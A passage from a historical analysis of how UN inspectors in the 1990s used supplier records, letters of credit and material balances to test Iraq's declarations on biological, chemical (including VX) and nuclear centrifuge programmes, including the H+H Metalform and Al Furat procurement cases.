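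UNSCOM also looked for records that a genuine animal feed plant should have left. Iraq claimed that Al Hakam would be one of the largest such plants in the world, but it could produce no public announcement of the project and no construction documents describing it as purely civilian. No foreign contractor or supplier had visited the site. When Iraq bought a fermenter (a tank for growing microorganisms) for the plant, it stated on the end-user certificate that a different organisation would install it somewhere else.

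UNSCOM considered the growth media alongside this evidence and concluded that Iraq had obtained, or tried to obtain, everything it needed to make biological weapons agents. Because Iraq could not account for the materials, UNSCOM saw a "high risk" that Iraq had used some of them for that purpose. This cautious wording was justified because UNSCOM had disproved Iraq's innocent explanations but had no production records and no weapon.

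### How the inspectors found the supplier

There are two accounts of how the inspectors traced the sales. According to UNMOVIC, they used the original packaging. According to a *New York Times* investigation summarised by JTA, a Jewish news agency, they used foreign intelligence. By this second account, UNSCOM's biological team had discovered TSMID by 1994 and suspected it of supplying a germ factory. In December 1994 the team wrote to a handful of governments asking about sales of biological materials to Iraq. Israel replied with copies of papers showing that Oxoid, a British company, had sold ten tons of growth media in the 1980s.

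UNMOVIC's references support part of this chronology, since they include an interview about TSMID that an inspection team held in November 1994, a month before the letters. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), dated June, confirms that governments were sending documents on the biological programme, although the ones it mentions arrived after the April report. UNMOVIC's omission of Oxoid does not count against the newspaper account, because UNMOVIC did not name suppliers.

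The two accounts can both be true. Inspectors could have learned the manufacturer's name from labels on the drums, then obtained the quantities from governments or the company. They could not have worked out the total from the labels alone, because some of the drums were missing. The Israeli papers were not enough either, because the ten tons they covered is only about a quarter of what TSMID imported in 1988. UNSCOM must have had other evidence for the rest, whether from the company's books, other sellers or Iraq.

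This reconstruction is plausible, but the accounts do not establish whether the packaging or the Israeli papers came first, or whether Oxoid was the company UNMOVIC had in mind. The newspaper relied on intelligence experts and emphasised their work, while UNMOVIC emphasised the work of its own profession. Nothing in JTA's summary suggests that Oxoid knew why Iraq wanted the powder. It was selling an ordinary product, and TSMID passed as an office of the Ministry of Trade.

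According to the same summary, UNSCOM might have had to clear Iraq without the Israeli documents. That is probably an overstatement, because the 22 tonnes in Iraqi stores would have lasted the hospitals 110 years, which was suspicious in itself. But Iraq could have replied that it had foolishly bought 22 tonnes and still had all of it. Inspectors could show that some of the powder was missing only if they had evidence of how much Iraq had bought.

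The inspectors were unlikely to get a reliable total from the buyer's records. TSMID's ledger of letters of credit might have shown the same purchases from the Iraqi side, but the inspectors did not receive it until 2002, and it lacked some entries and did not fully describe the goods. Iraq had also paid for some small orders of growth media through its embassies' bank accounts, without letters of credit.

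### The admission of 1 July 1995

In March 1995 at least two members of the Security Council began to press for an end to the trade sanctions, according to *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*, but the evidence of the growth media convinced them that Iraq was hiding a major programme.

The evidence did not immediately convince Iraq to confess. Iraq still demanded that UNSCOM close the other files first, and when Ekeus came to Baghdad at the end of May, Iraqi officials refused even to meet the biological experts he had brought. In June UNSCOM reported to the Council that most of the work on chemical weapons and missiles was done but the biological file was blocked. It said the new documents from governments had strengthened its suspicions.

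Ekeus returned on 30 June, and Tariq Aziz told him that the Iraqi government had found enough positive in the June report to address the biological issue. The next day Iraq gave a short oral presentation, which the United Nations summarised in its *Note by the Secretary-General* (October 1995). Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme from April 1986 to September 1990 and had produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam, but denied putting them into weapons. JTA identifies the official who made the admission as Rihab Taha, whom UNMOVIC identifies as the technical head of Al Hakam.

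Hussein Kamel did not leave Baghdad for another five weeks, so his defection cannot have caused this admission, though later accounts sometimes merge the two events. According to a US intelligence estimate quoted in *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, Iraq admitted both the offensive programme and the production of 30,000 litres of concentrated agents only because of the "irrefutable evidence" of growth media purchases. That is a reasonable explanation for the first admission. But the 30,000 litres appears to be the rounded sum of three figures that Iraq declared after mid-August, after Kamel had left: 19,000 litres of botulinum toxin, 8,500 of anthrax and 2,200 of aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould.

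The growth media was only part of the reason for Iraq's admission in July. The sanctions probably contributed too, since Iraq held out for almost twelve weeks after UNSCOM published the balance and made the admission only when it thought it might soon be able to sell oil again. The prospect of oil revenue gave Iraq more to gain by abandoning its story about ten researchers, which it might have persuaded the Council to accept if there had been no evidence against it.

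### The figures that fitted the gap

Iraq now said it had used the missing growth media to make biological agents. It therefore had to declare how much agent it had produced and how much media it had used. It drafted a new disclosure in the second half of July, and UNSCOM sent a team to Baghdad to review it.

The team found a pattern in the draft's omissions, which appeared designed to hide any evidence that Iraq had filled weapons or that the military was involved. The October report to the United Nations also states that UNSCOM strongly suspected Iraq of manipulating its figures for agent production and media consumption to produce a credible explanation for the missing media described in the April report.

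Iraq had read in the April report that inspectors were looking for 17 tonnes of growth media. It could easily have worked backwards from that number to a level of production that would have used up the media. The material balance would then have come out right whether or not Iraq had produced those amounts.

Before April, a declaration that explained the 17 missing tonnes would have been good evidence of honesty. An honest declaration would almost always have matched the inspectors' figure, while a false one might have come close perhaps one time in ten, so a match would have been about ten times as likely from an honest declaration. Once Iraq knew the figure, a false declaration could match it just as easily, so a match was no longer evidence of honesty.

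Iraq already knew how much growth media it had bought, but the report showed it how much UNSCOM knew about, and therefore the least it had to explain. UNSCOM had mentioned the purchases of 1989 and 1990 but not their weight. If Iraq fitted its account to a gap of 17 tonnes and the real gap was closer to 20, the remaining sales records could still have shown the account to be false.

The team strongly advised Iraq not to submit the draft as it stood, but Iraq submitted a similar formal declaration anyway on 4 August. UNSCOM still considered it a breakthrough, because Iraq had now admitted in writing that the programme was offensive. UNSCOM began to check the details, partly by asking governments for more information about suppliers. On 17 August, ten days after Hussein Kamel's departure, Iraq told Ekeus to disregard the declaration and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads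 with biological agents.

The withdrawal showed that the August declaration was false, but the suspicion that Iraq had adjusted its growth media figures to match the gap remained unproven. Iraq's later declarations did not settle the matter, and some of the growth media was still unexplained in 2003.

UNSCOM had good reason to publish the balance despite this risk. It had to persuade the Council not to lift sanctions, and a detailed public account was more convincing than a general claim that Iraq was lying. Even if UNSCOM had briefed Council members privately and told Iraq only that its explanation had failed, any member that wanted to end the sanctions could have passed the figures to Baghdad.

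A safer compromise would have been to publish the total and keep the details secret. A seller's invoices normally list the type, quantity and date of each delivery. A false account has to match all of these, not just one sum, which is much harder for a government that has not seen the invoices. Inspectors could also have asked Iraq for its own breakdown of every purchase and use before revealing what records they held.

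Iraq disclosed its missile work in a similar way. UNSCOM found that before mid-August 1995, Iraq mostly provided new data only when there were clear signs that the inspectors already had information from elsewhere. When inspectors showed Iraq a record, it usually admitted little more than the record already proved.

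## Chemical weapons: letters of credit, precursors and VX

Iraq admitted making chemical weapons, though it denied for four years that it had made biological ones. *Iraq and Chemical & Biological Warfare* (Guthrie and Robinson, 2007), a chronology compiled largely from United Nations papers and press reports, puts Iraq's declared production at 4,340.5 tonnes of chemical agents as of April 1994. The inspectors therefore had to find out whether Iraq had made more than it admitted, and whether any was left. Import records helped them set an upper limit on how much it could have made. For the nerve agent VX, that limit was hundreds of times higher than the amount Iraq declared, and the import records could not show where between the two the true amount lay.

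### Counting the ingredients

A given weight of precursor can yield only a limited amount of agent. If inspectors know how much precursor a country acquired and how much was left over or destroyed, they can calculate the most agent it could have made.

This was possible in Iraq because the programme relied heavily on foreign chemicals. In its early stages it imported all its precursors, according to the United Nations report of April 1995. UNMOVIC's *The Chemical Weapons Programme* traces the dependence to the mid-1970s, when a research institute in Baghdad established business relations with about 30 major foreign organisations and companies, which supplied precursors, laboratory instruments and process equipment. By April 1994 Iraq had declared 17,657 tonnes of traceable precursor imports. It made smaller but not trivial amounts itself, including, by its own account, 660 tonnes of one key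 precursor.

Such a calculation is less exact than counting missiles, because chemists waste some of their ingredients. Iraq's mustard agent was at least 80 per cent pure, but its tabun, a nerve agent, was never more than 60 per cent pure. Sellers' records might show that a country bought enough precursor for 1,000 tonnes of agent, while the country declares that it made only 600 tonnes because the process worked badly. Inspectors who do not know the true yield cannot tell whether it made 600 tonnes, or made 700 and hid 100.

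In March 1995, Iraq submitted a new chemical declaration that cut its declared agent production by 290 tonnes, most of it mustard. This left Iraq with less agent to account for. But if it had made less agent, it should also have used less precursor, unless its yields had been worse than it previously said. UNSCOM was still checking the new figures that summer.

The amount destroyed was also hard to total. Between 1992 and 1994, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of nearly 1.8 million litres, more than 1,040 tonnes and 648 barrels of about 45 different precursors. To combine these figures, inspectors would have needed to know the density of each liquid and how full the barrels were. They presumably had more detailed records for individual chemicals, but they would have needed such records for all of them.

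### The handwritten list

In April 1994 a seven-member UNSCOM team went to Iraq to question senior officials about the chemical programme. Iraq gave the team a handwritten list of the letters of credit it had authorised for the programme's imports, and claimed the list covered all its procurement. The UN's October 1994 progress report, quoted by Guthrie and Robinson, called the team's work a "major breakthrough".

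Until then, Iraq had handed over few documents, claiming to have destroyed all those on its past programmes. Inspectors could use the list to find purchases they had not thought to ask about, and to identify the foreign banks and sellers that held records of the same payments.

But someone in Iraq had compiled the list by hand. It was not a bank record, and its compiler could have left out any purchase the government wanted to hide. To test whether it was complete, the inspectors needed to learn of purchases from another source and check whether the list included them.

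They also had trouble working out what Iraq had bought, because some of the descriptions were too general. This is a common weakness of payment records, since a bank needs to know that the seller has presented the right papers and has little use for a chemical specification. If an entry had read only "industrial chemicals", for example, it could have referred to a precursor or to supplies for a water treatment plant. The seller's invoice would normally have shown which it was.

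To get the invoices, UNSCOM had to ask the governments of the countries where the sellers were based, and the October report described corroboration from them as difficult to get. In May 1994 Gordon Oehler, a senior official of the US Central Intelligence Agency, told a Senate committee that the agency had known of Iraq's purchases for chemical weapons as they happened during the 1980s. The agency had not necessarily shared that information with UNSCOM.

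In the same October report, UNSCOM said it was "approaching a full understanding" of Iraq's past programmes, although it was still trying to verify what Iraq had said about foreign supplies. By June 1995 several governments had sent UNSCOM many documents about sales by companies in their territories, which it had not finished analysing.

With the help of supplier governments, UNSCOM could confirm the munitions imports that Iraq had declared, but it could not be sure that Iraq had declared them all. Another company, which nobody had thought to ask, might have delivered more.

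### Equipment missing from the declarations

The inspectors could check process equipment more strictly than chemicals, because production does not use it up. By April 1995 UNSCOM had tagged 240 key pieces of production equipment, including reaction vessels, heat exchangers and distillation columns, and had supervised the destruction of 40 of them. It estimated that the Gulf War had destroyed another 50 pieces it knew Iraq had imported.

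Inspectors used suppliers' data to find dozens of undeclared pieces of equipment. They started with a seller's list of deliveries, crossed off every item that Iraq had declared or that they had already tagged, and asked Iraq to explain the rest. A missing vessel was harder to explain away than a missing tonne of precursor, because accounting for it did not require estimating a yield.

The customer's name was a less reliable guide. In late 1978 or early 1979, Iraq closed the research institute that had begun the chemical work, but UNMOVIC found that Iraq kept using the institute's name to buy equipment for other organisations' projects. A foreign company's records could therefore have shown deliveries to a customer that no longer existed.

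Sales records could have shown inspectors that equipment existed, but not where it was at a given time. Before the inspectors arrived in 1991, Iraq removed 197 pieces of glass production equipment from its main chemical weapons plant, according to UNSCOM. It moved them repeatedly around Baghdad in shipping containers until 1996. The team that monitored Iraq's chemical industry was still finding undeclared dual-use equipment in December 1995.

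A full inventory would have shown how fast Iraq could make chemical agents, but not how much it had made. Oehler testified that by early 1990 US intelligence had calculated that the main plant, at Muthanna, could produce more than 2,000 tonnes of blister and nerve agents a year. Iraq's March 1995 figures for its three main agents add up to 3,850 tonnes for the whole programme, less than two years' output at that rate. The two figures could both be right if the plant usually ran well below capacity or reached that capacity only late in the war with Iran.

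### VX before August 1995

In the spring of 1995, Iraq described its work on VX as a short laboratory project that had failed. It said the work ran from April 1987 to September 1988 and produced 260 kg of VX, though it had earlier declared only 160 kg. Iraq said it gave up because the agent was unstable and of poor quality. It admitted filling three aerial bombs with VX as an experiment and making 10 tonnes of an intermediate, a chemical produced on the way to the final agent. UNSCOM considered this intermediate useful only for making VX.

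Iraq also acknowledged importing 250 tonnes of one VX precursor and 200 tonnes of another in late 1987 and early 1988. In April UNSCOM calculated that the precursors Iraq could not definitively account for were enough to make at least 200 to 250 tonnes of VX. The lower figure is about 770 times the amount of VX Iraq said it had made.

A gap of similar proportions had disproved Iraq's story about the growth media, but the gap for VX was less damaging because Iraq admitted buying the chemicals to make a weapon and claimed only that the project had failed. A government that expected to succeed might well order hundreds of tonnes of precursors before its chemists had solved every problem. The sellers' files would look the same whether or not the chemists later succeeded.

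The inspectors therefore looked for the leftover chemicals. Iraq said it had burned the remaining intermediate in early 1988 and that Gulf War bombing had destroyed 213 tonnes of one precursor. It said it had got rid of 247 tonnes of the other in 1991 by scattering it on the ground and burying it in pits. UNSCOM found traces of both precursors at the places Iraq named, but could not confirm the quantities.

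Iraq then provided more details of the burial sites and some original purchase documents. The United Nations reported that by June inspectors had confirmed from samples that some of the pure chemical was in the pits. The pits were also about the right size for the declared amount. This was good evidence that Iraq had buried some of the precursor, but the size of the pits showed only how much they could have held, not how much Iraq had put in them.

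### The assessment of June 1995

UNSCOM told the Security Council on 20 June 1995 that it had a good overall picture of Iraq's past chemical weapons capabilities and that the essential elements of those capabilities no longer existed. It judged that the remaining uncertainties about chemical weapons and missiles were too small to affect whether Iraq had met Resolution 687's requirements in those fields. It also said the uncertainties did not "present a pattern consistent with efforts to conceal" a programme to keep prohibited weapons. UNSCOM added that it would keep investigating but could never verify every item after two wars and Iraq's secret destruction of weapons and records.

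UNSCOM had some grounds for confidence. It had overseen the destruction of more than 480,000 litres of chemical agents and more than 28,000 munitions, and its monitors were working at Iraq's chemical plants. But when it reached this conclusion, it had not finished analysing the suppliers' documents and had only partly checked the VX precursors. In fourteen months of work on the letters of credit and governments' replies, UNSCOM had not found a large hidden programme. It seems to have treated that as evidence that there was none, although it knew its records were incomplete.

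UNSCOM also wrongly reasoned that empty munitions mattered less now that it knew what had happened to the agents and precursors. Iraq had confirmed in writing that it had acquired all the munition types in question solely for chemical weapons. Then, in August, it admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, although it had previously declared them as chemical weapons. Even a perfect count of the casings would not have revealed this. Iraq now had to explain what had become of the chemical agents that had supposedly filled those munitions.

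### What the August documents revealed

Iraqi documents that UNSCOM acquired on 20 August 1995 showed that Iraq's spring account of VX was false. Iraq still insisted in September that its March declaration was complete, and admitted to a larger programme only after inspectors confronted it with the new evidence. The table compares the two accounts, using the United Nations reports of October and December 1995.

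| | Iraq's account in spring 1995 | Account after August 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Period of work | April 1987 to September 1988 | At least May 1985 to December 1990 (UNSCOM's finding) |
| Intermediate produced | 10 tonnes | 65 tonnes in 1990 (Iraq's admission) |
| VX produced | 260 kg | 1.8 tonnes in 1988 and 1.5 tonnes in 1990 (Iraq's draft declaration) |
| Scale | Laboratory | Industrial (UNSCOM's conclusion) |
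| Stability of the product | Too unstable to continue | Storage problems solved (UNSCOM); still a reason for stopping in 1990 (Iraq) |

The 65 tonnes of intermediate would have been enough to make about 90 tonnes of VX. UNSCOM also now estimated that Iraq could have made more than 400 tonnes of VX from its stocks of the two imported precursors, up from at least 200 to 250 tonnes in its April estimate. UNSCOM did not explain the increase, and its figures for the imports had hardly changed, so an upper limit of this kind evidently depends a good deal on the assumptions behind it.

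The evidence became weaker the closer it came to the finished weapon. Foreign companies could confirm the imports, which were enough to make more than 400 tonnes of VX. Iraq itself admitted how much of the intermediate it had, which was enough for about 90 tonnes. Almost the only evidence for its declared output of 3.3 tonnes was its own statements. By January 1999 Iraq had raised that figure to 3.9 tonnes and provided documents for its production in 1988, but UNSCOM still had no verifiable evidence for 1990. The question was still unresolved in 2003.

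An Iraqi document from 1989 proposed a strategic store of a substance one step short of VX, so that Iraq could use it at any time. No supplier could have provided this document, which is hard to reconcile with a project that had failed the year before. But it was only a proposal and does not prove that Iraq created the store.

The cache also contained purchasing and financial records for the Muthanna State Establishment, which ran the main chemical weapons plant. They showed at least $100 million in purchases that Iraq had not declared, although it had said it had declared all its purchases. Its 1994 claim that the handwritten list covered all procurement was therefore almost certainly false too.

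Financial totals can reveal omissions that a list of goods cannot. If an organisation spent $500 million and its declared purchases add up to $400 million, $100 million is unaccounted for. That money might have gone on precursors, building work or something harmless, and inspectors would still need contracts or invoices to find out which. UNSCOM believed that Iraq was withholding more of its records on procurement networks and sources of supply.

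The discovery reflects poorly on the earlier search for foreign records. UNSCOM had not reported a shortfall of this size before it obtained the cache, and it needed Iraq's internal accounts to learn how much it had missed. The search may have fallen short because governments were slow to reply, or because the list's vague descriptions were hard to match against their files.

After the exposure, Iraq admitted as little as it could. On 7 October it handed over revised chapters of its chemical declaration that dealt only with the shortcomings inspectors had already raised as examples. UNSCOM concluded that the new information invalidated the material balances in the March declaration, and required a new one. The United Nations reported in December that Iraq had agreed, in talks that ended early that month, to draw up a completely new balance from documents rather than from the memories of those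 involved.

### When the ingredients were home-made

Even complete foreign records would not have accounted for all of Iraq's precursors, because Iraq had been learning to make its own. Iraq said it could already produce several sarin and tabun precursors in quantity or was close to doing so. The August documents described efforts to make other precursors from common industrial chemicals. These chemicals have so many civilian uses that a country can buy them in bulk without attracting attention, and a seller's records would reveal little about why the buyer wanted them.

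Home production adds to the amount acquired, but only the government under inspection has records of it. Home production also makes the amount left over less informative. Suppose a country imports 200 tonnes of a precursor, secretly makes another 50 tonnes, and uses 50 tonnes to produce a weapon. It can then show inspectors 200 tonnes in storage, which matches the foreign sales records, so it will appear to have used none.

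Iraq declared importing 200 tonnes of one VX precursor but losing 213 tonnes of it to bombing. The difference is most likely due to rounding, because UNSCOM later described the stock as "over 200 tons". But the August documents showed that Iraq had also been trying to make this chemical, and import records alone could not rule out that some of the 213 tonnes was made in Iraq.

The inspectors had the same difficulty deciding where to look. In late 1995 Iraq admitted that in 1988 it had planned to move precursor production to civilian chemical plants, where buyers would have had an ordinary reason to order industrial chemicals. Iraq had also received foreign technical support to develop a process for making a VX precursor, and foreign technicians had worked at Muthanna. Such advice does not pass through customs, but payment for it may leave a bank record.

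Iraq's engineering works could make some of the process equipment for the plants, but they still needed corrosion-resistant alloys from abroad. Inspectors could therefore have used records of alloy sales to detect that Iraq was expanding its capacity, even after it stopped buying finished vessels. They could not have used those records to work out how many tonnes of precursor the new vessels produced.

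## Nuclear weapons: tracing the centrifuge suppliers

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed to separate the form of uranium that can fuel a nuclear weapon. Building one requires unusually strong, light materials and very precise machine tools. Few companies sell these, so investigators can hope to question most of them.

Iraq began its centrifuge programme in 1987 and relied heavily on western European companies, especially German ones. The IAEA reported that in October 1991 Iraq again told its Action Team that it had disclosed all its work on uranium enrichment, the process centrifuges carry out. Three months later the team confronted Iraqi officials with German sales data, and they admitted buying enough material for thousands of centrifuges. But supplier records contained no sign of a faster plan to build a bomb from reactor fuel, which Iraq disclosed only in August 1995.

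### Checking each machine with its maker

According to Albright's *Preventing Illegal Exports* (2001), the Action Team obtained purchasing data from Iraq and systematically checked them against supplier, trade and intelligence records. A former inspector describes the routine in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations from PNNL, an American government laboratory. Inspectors noted the model and serial number of almost every machine they found that had been used in the nuclear programme or could have been. They then wrote to the manufacturer or trader, through its government, to ask when it had sold the machine and whether it had sold Iraq any others. If a company said it had sold five, the inspectors went back to Iraq and asked for the other four.

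With this method, inspectors could start from a single machine without a complete list of suppliers, but they needed a legible label. The IAEA (1991) reported after its eighth inspection, in November, that Iraq had removed manufacturers' name tags and filed away serial numbers. Some details that inspectors had seen on one piece of equipment in October were under fresh paint a month later. At the Badr factory, someone had removed the maker's details from the main drive of every machine tool except one, and inspectors copied down the details that remained.

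Despite this, the team had by then firmly identified the makers of most of the centrifuge programme's equipment. It also used sellers' papers to check Iraq's uranium stocks. Portugal had supplied 946 drums of uranium concentrate, and their weights matched the shipper's list except for about 40 kg missing from one damaged drum. But inspectors could not match 100 of the drums individually because Iraq had painted them and erased their numbers.

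Matching specifications sometimes helped identify a customer that a broker had concealed. Iraq was also trying to enrich uranium with huge electromagnets, and one of its state companies ordered six iron pieces for them from a western European foundry. At about the same time, a European company ordered 28 iron pieces from the same foundry, six of them with specifications identical to the Iraqi order. The foundry sent the second order to a German port, where someone redirected it. The shipping papers would have led only to the port, but the foundry's managers gave the IAEA the drawing for the first order, and the matching specifications tied the second order to Iraq.

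The managers added that the intermediary would have ordered more if the foundry could have delivered fast enough. Inspectors had also seen more such pieces in Iraq than the foundry's deliveries could account for, so they concluded that at least one other contract must exist.

### H+H Metalform

H+H Metalform was a German company that made machines for shaping thin, precise metal tubes. In 1987 it won a contract worth 27.4 million deutschmarks to make them for Iraq's missile programme. It had seven employees, and its sales three years earlier had been about one million marks. When banks refused to lend it the money to build the machines, its co-owner Dietrich Hinze told the Iraqis he would have to turn the contract down. Safa al-Habobi, who ran the Iraqi arms complex that had placed the order, had the company audited and offered a ten-year loan of 5.5 million marks. In return, an Iraqi company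 would own half of H+H for those ten years and take half the profits.

Albright reports that the Iraqis never tried to influence how H+H was run. They had little need to, since the company depended on their orders. By early 1988 the centrifuge programme was having trouble making parts, and one of its senior scientists said he went to H+H for help, according to *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology* on exportcontrols.info, a website of Albright's research group, the Institute for Science and International Security. Hinze remembered a more gradual approach, in which the Iraqis did not mention centrifuges.

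In December 1988 H+H signed a contract worth 6.3 million marks for a tube-forming machine and related equipment, which went to Iraq by truck through Turkey a year later. An ordinary sale like this would have left ordinary records. H+H also worked as Iraq's buying agent. When the Iraqis wanted a product, Hinze telephoned the companies that made it until one agreed to see them, then often drove the delegation there himself. H+H might not appear in the resulting contract, but the commissions in its accounts were a clue. Albright puts its Iraqi business at about 40 million marks for machines and 16 million in commissions, which is a lot of commission for a company that supposedly made its living from machines.

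The most valuable thing H+H gave Iraq was access to German centrifuge experts. Two of them, Walter Busse and Bruno Stemmler, had worked on centrifuges at MAN, an engineering company. In August 1988 they flew to Baghdad with Hinze, and Stemmler carried a bag of classified documents that no customs office recorded. H+H paid some of the experts' fees and travel costs and recovered the money by adding it to its equipment contracts with Iraq, so an inspector who obtained the invoices would have seen only slightly more expensive machines.

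German police questioned Hinze and the experts in July 1989 but released them without charge. In 1994 a German court convicted senior H+H officials of breaking export laws on conventional arms and missiles. Prosecutors learned the details of the centrifuge work in 1995 and 1996 but brought no further charges.

The trial produced evidence about what people had known, which trade records rarely contain. H+H employees testified that they had known the tubes they were making for Iraq were for uranium separation and had discussed this over meals. Hinze denied knowing this at the time. A colleague of Stemmler's said Stemmler asked him in September 1988 for centrifuge documents or rejected parts and told him Iraq or Iran wanted them.

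Another former MAN employee, Karl Heinz Schaab, described his dealings to a Munich court in 1999. His small company, Rosch, made carbon-fibre centrifuge parts for Iraq. In his account, published by ISIS, the Iraqis collected the parts from his premises by car, so he could say that Rosch had not exported them. A supplier's own records can also mislead if the supplier expects someone to read them. Investigators who raided Rosch in the early 1990s found reports of Schaab's trips to Iraq, but exportcontrols.info concludes that he had written them to hide the centrifuge work.

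Investigators could also compare what Rosch had received with what Iraq had expected to pay. The company's records showed receipts of about one million marks, while documents found in Iraq listed quotations from Rosch worth 2.5 million. Undelivered goods and unpaid fees explain most of the difference. Schaab never supplied about one million marks' worth of the goods quoted, and never received much of a further fee of 350,000, which leaves between 1.15 and 1.5 million. It is still unclear whether Iraq also paid into a hidden account, because Schaab supplied other goods that were not on the list and reportedly had a secret Swiss bank account.

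### The orders for Al Furat

In late 1988, before it had a working centrifuge prototype, Iraq decided to build a factory at Al Furat, south of Baghdad, that could make 1,000 centrifuges a year and later 4,000. Iraqi officials knew that if the design changed they might waste what they had bought, but they feared that waiting would give Western intelligence agencies time to notice and interfere.

Most of the main orders are listed below, with dates from exportcontrols.info's *Table List of Key Contracts or Orders*. The exact dates are when a bank issued the letter of credit, so some contracts are older. H+H, for example, signed its contract the month before.

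| Date | Goods | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 1988 | Machine tools (first of several orders) | Schaublin |
| 19 January 1989 | Aluminium tubes | VAW |
| 22 January 1989 | Tube-forming machine | H+H Metalform |
| 22 January 1989 | Machine tool | Neu-Magdeburger |
| 22 January 1989 | Aluminium forgings | Metalchem |
| 24 January 1989 | High-strength steel | Eurocom |
| 30 January 1989 | Welding machine | Leybold |
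| February 1989 | Furnaces | Degussa/Leybold |
| 21 March 1989 | Balancing machines | Reutlinger |
| 28 September 1989 | Factory building | ITSC |
| 7 November 1989 | Factory building | Interatom |
| 11 June 1990 | Power supplies | SEG |

Each order had a plausible civilian explanation. The Iraqis told VAW that the tubes they wanted from it were for the oil industry, and told Interatom that the building they wanted from it would be a workshop for making tubes. But in twelve days in January 1989, Iraq opened letters of credit with six companies for metal and for the machines to shape and weld it. The two buildings it ordered that autumn had clean rooms, which an oil company would not normally need for its pipes. Together, the orders matched what a factory for high-precision metal tubes would need.

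The sellers could not easily notice this, because each saw only its own part of the project. Iraq even kept its centrifuge specialists away from Interatom so that the company would not learn what it was building. A bank that handled several of the letters of credit could have seen more of the plan than any manufacturer. Still, the pattern is much easier to see in a list that researchers compiled years later than it was in 1989, when an official would have had to pick these dozen orders out of all Iraq's industrial imports.

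The list also shows only what Iraq intended to build. The contractors were due to finish the buildings in late 1990 but were far behind schedule, and Interatom's building contained no centrifuges when the Gulf War began.

Inspectors could have good records of an order and still not know where the goods were. In September 1989 Iraq opened a letter of credit for 669,207 Swiss francs with Alwo, a Swiss company, for a machine to make carbon-fibre parts. The embargo of August 1990 blocked delivery, so the Iraqis had Alwo send the machine to a front company in Singapore and then sent it on to Jordan, where the embargo stopped it again. The Action Team learned of the machine in 1995 and found it in a warehouse in Amman.

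### The confrontation of January 1992

In the winter of 1991–92, the German government gave the inspectors details of what German companies had sold to the centrifuge programme. An inspection team arrived in Baghdad on 11 January. The next day its leaders presented the evidence to Iraqi officials and asked why they had not declared the goods. On 13 January, after a series of short-notice inspections, the Iraqis admitted for the first time that they had received the goods, according to *U.N. Team Finds New Iraqi Nuclear Evidence* (1992), an American government news report.

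The table gives the main quantities from the IAEA's *Informe de la novena inspección sobre el terreno del OIEA* (1992), the Spanish text of the inspection report, and from the IAEA (1992) report on the inspection that followed in February.

| Goods | Quantity | How Iraq came to admit them | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium tubes | 384 tonnes, of two types | Confirmed supplier data | 6,000 centrifuges, from the smaller batch |
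| Magnet pieces and iron cores | 240,000 and 10,000 | Confirmed supplier data | 10,000 centrifuges |
| Maraging steel, a high-strength alloy | 100 tonnes | Iraq added it | About 5,000 centrifuges |
| Aluminium forgings | Not stated | Iraq added them | Several thousand centrifuges |

Germany described part of this in a letter of 17 January, which the IAEA attached to its report. According to the letter, a German company had supplied the magnet pieces and cores to Iraq's State Electrical Industries Establishment in several shipments between January and May 1990. The establishment was an ordinary buyer of motor parts, so only the quantity was unusual, as it had been with the growth media.

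Iraq voluntarily disclosed the steel, perhaps the most important material of all. It had good reason to think the inspectors would find out anyway, because German authorities at Frankfurt airport had already stopped 1.5 tonnes of centrifuge parts made from this steel, on their way from Switzerland to Iraq.

The estimates in the last column are upper limits, like UNSCOM's figure for VX. They assume that Iraq could have turned all the metal into good parts, but its own experts expected to reject half of some components. Experts quoted in the American news report said that the finished centrifuges could have produced enough uranium for three or four bombs a year, but the IAEA's specialists judged that Iraq was not yet ready for large-scale production, though it might have succeeded in time. They also judged that Iraq had been buying materials as opportunities arose, before settling on a design.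 They found no sign of the many finished components that a working plant would have needed.

Iraq said it had destroyed all these goods after the war, before inspections began. It had melted the steel and aluminium and ground the magnets to powder. Officials argued that Iraq technically no longer had any special steel or alloys, so the Security Council's resolutions did not oblige it to declare them. But Resolution 707 covered every aspect of the programmes, including what Iraq had destroyed.

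In February the inspectors sorted 100 steel ingots by size, weighed a random sample from each group and estimated the total weight at 95.6 tonnes. This was close to the 96.75 tonnes Iraq had declared, which excluded a small amount it had disclosed earlier. But the estimate had a margin of error of 10 per cent, or nearly 10 tonnes, which by the IAEA's conversion was enough steel for almost 500 centrifuges. The melted aluminium also roughly matched Iraq's account.

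The inspectors had less success with the machine tools. Iraq had ordered 15 from one European manufacturer and received ten. It said these were the ten machines under IAEA seal at Badr, but the inspectors could not confirm this. Iraq had removed the labels, which made the check much harder.

Iraq still would not say who had sold it some of the goods. During the February inspection, its officials maintained that the IAEA had found almost everything important about the nuclear programme except its suppliers. The agency therefore sent samples of the steel for laboratory analysis, partly to find out who had made it.

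### Naming the companies

UNSCOM and UNMOVIC rarely identified suppliers, but the IAEA published some names early. Its report on the November 1991 inspection listed the makers of the main centrifuge equipment, including H+H and Leybold. The IAEA judged that companies that had supplied specially adapted equipment must have known, or could reasonably have guessed, its purpose.

A former IAEA official recalls in the PNNL conversations that the decision was very controversial. The equipment had not been under export controls, so a company could appear in a United Nations report on nuclear weapons without having broken any law. Several company and government representatives came to Vienna, where the IAEA is based, and were very upset. The official still thought publication was right because he believed it had helped persuade states to assist the inspectors.

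Germany's cooperation may not support him, even though it came within weeks of the November report. Germany's letter responded to the findings of the sixth and seventh inspections, and the government may have decided to help before it read the eighth report. Moreover, UNMOVIC found that states shared their most sensitive information only when they trusted inspectors to keep it secret.

The two experiences can be reconciled. The IAEA named the makers of machines that its inspectors had seen in Iraq, but not the foundry that had given it a drawing. A company therefore had a reason to cooperate before inspectors found its equipment. The IAEA withheld other purchasing data because early disclosure could have compromised the investigation, but naming the machine makers revealed little to Iraq, which already knew which machines the inspectors had examined.

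### Rashdiya and the reactor fuel

During the January 1992 visit, inspectors also searched Rashdiya, a complex on the northern edge of Baghdad that had been the main research site for the centrifuge programme. Iraqi officials described it as an engineering centre that dealt mainly with water treatment. The offices were mostly empty and contained no records, but the inspectors found no evidence of nuclear work. The site's full significance became clear only in 1995.

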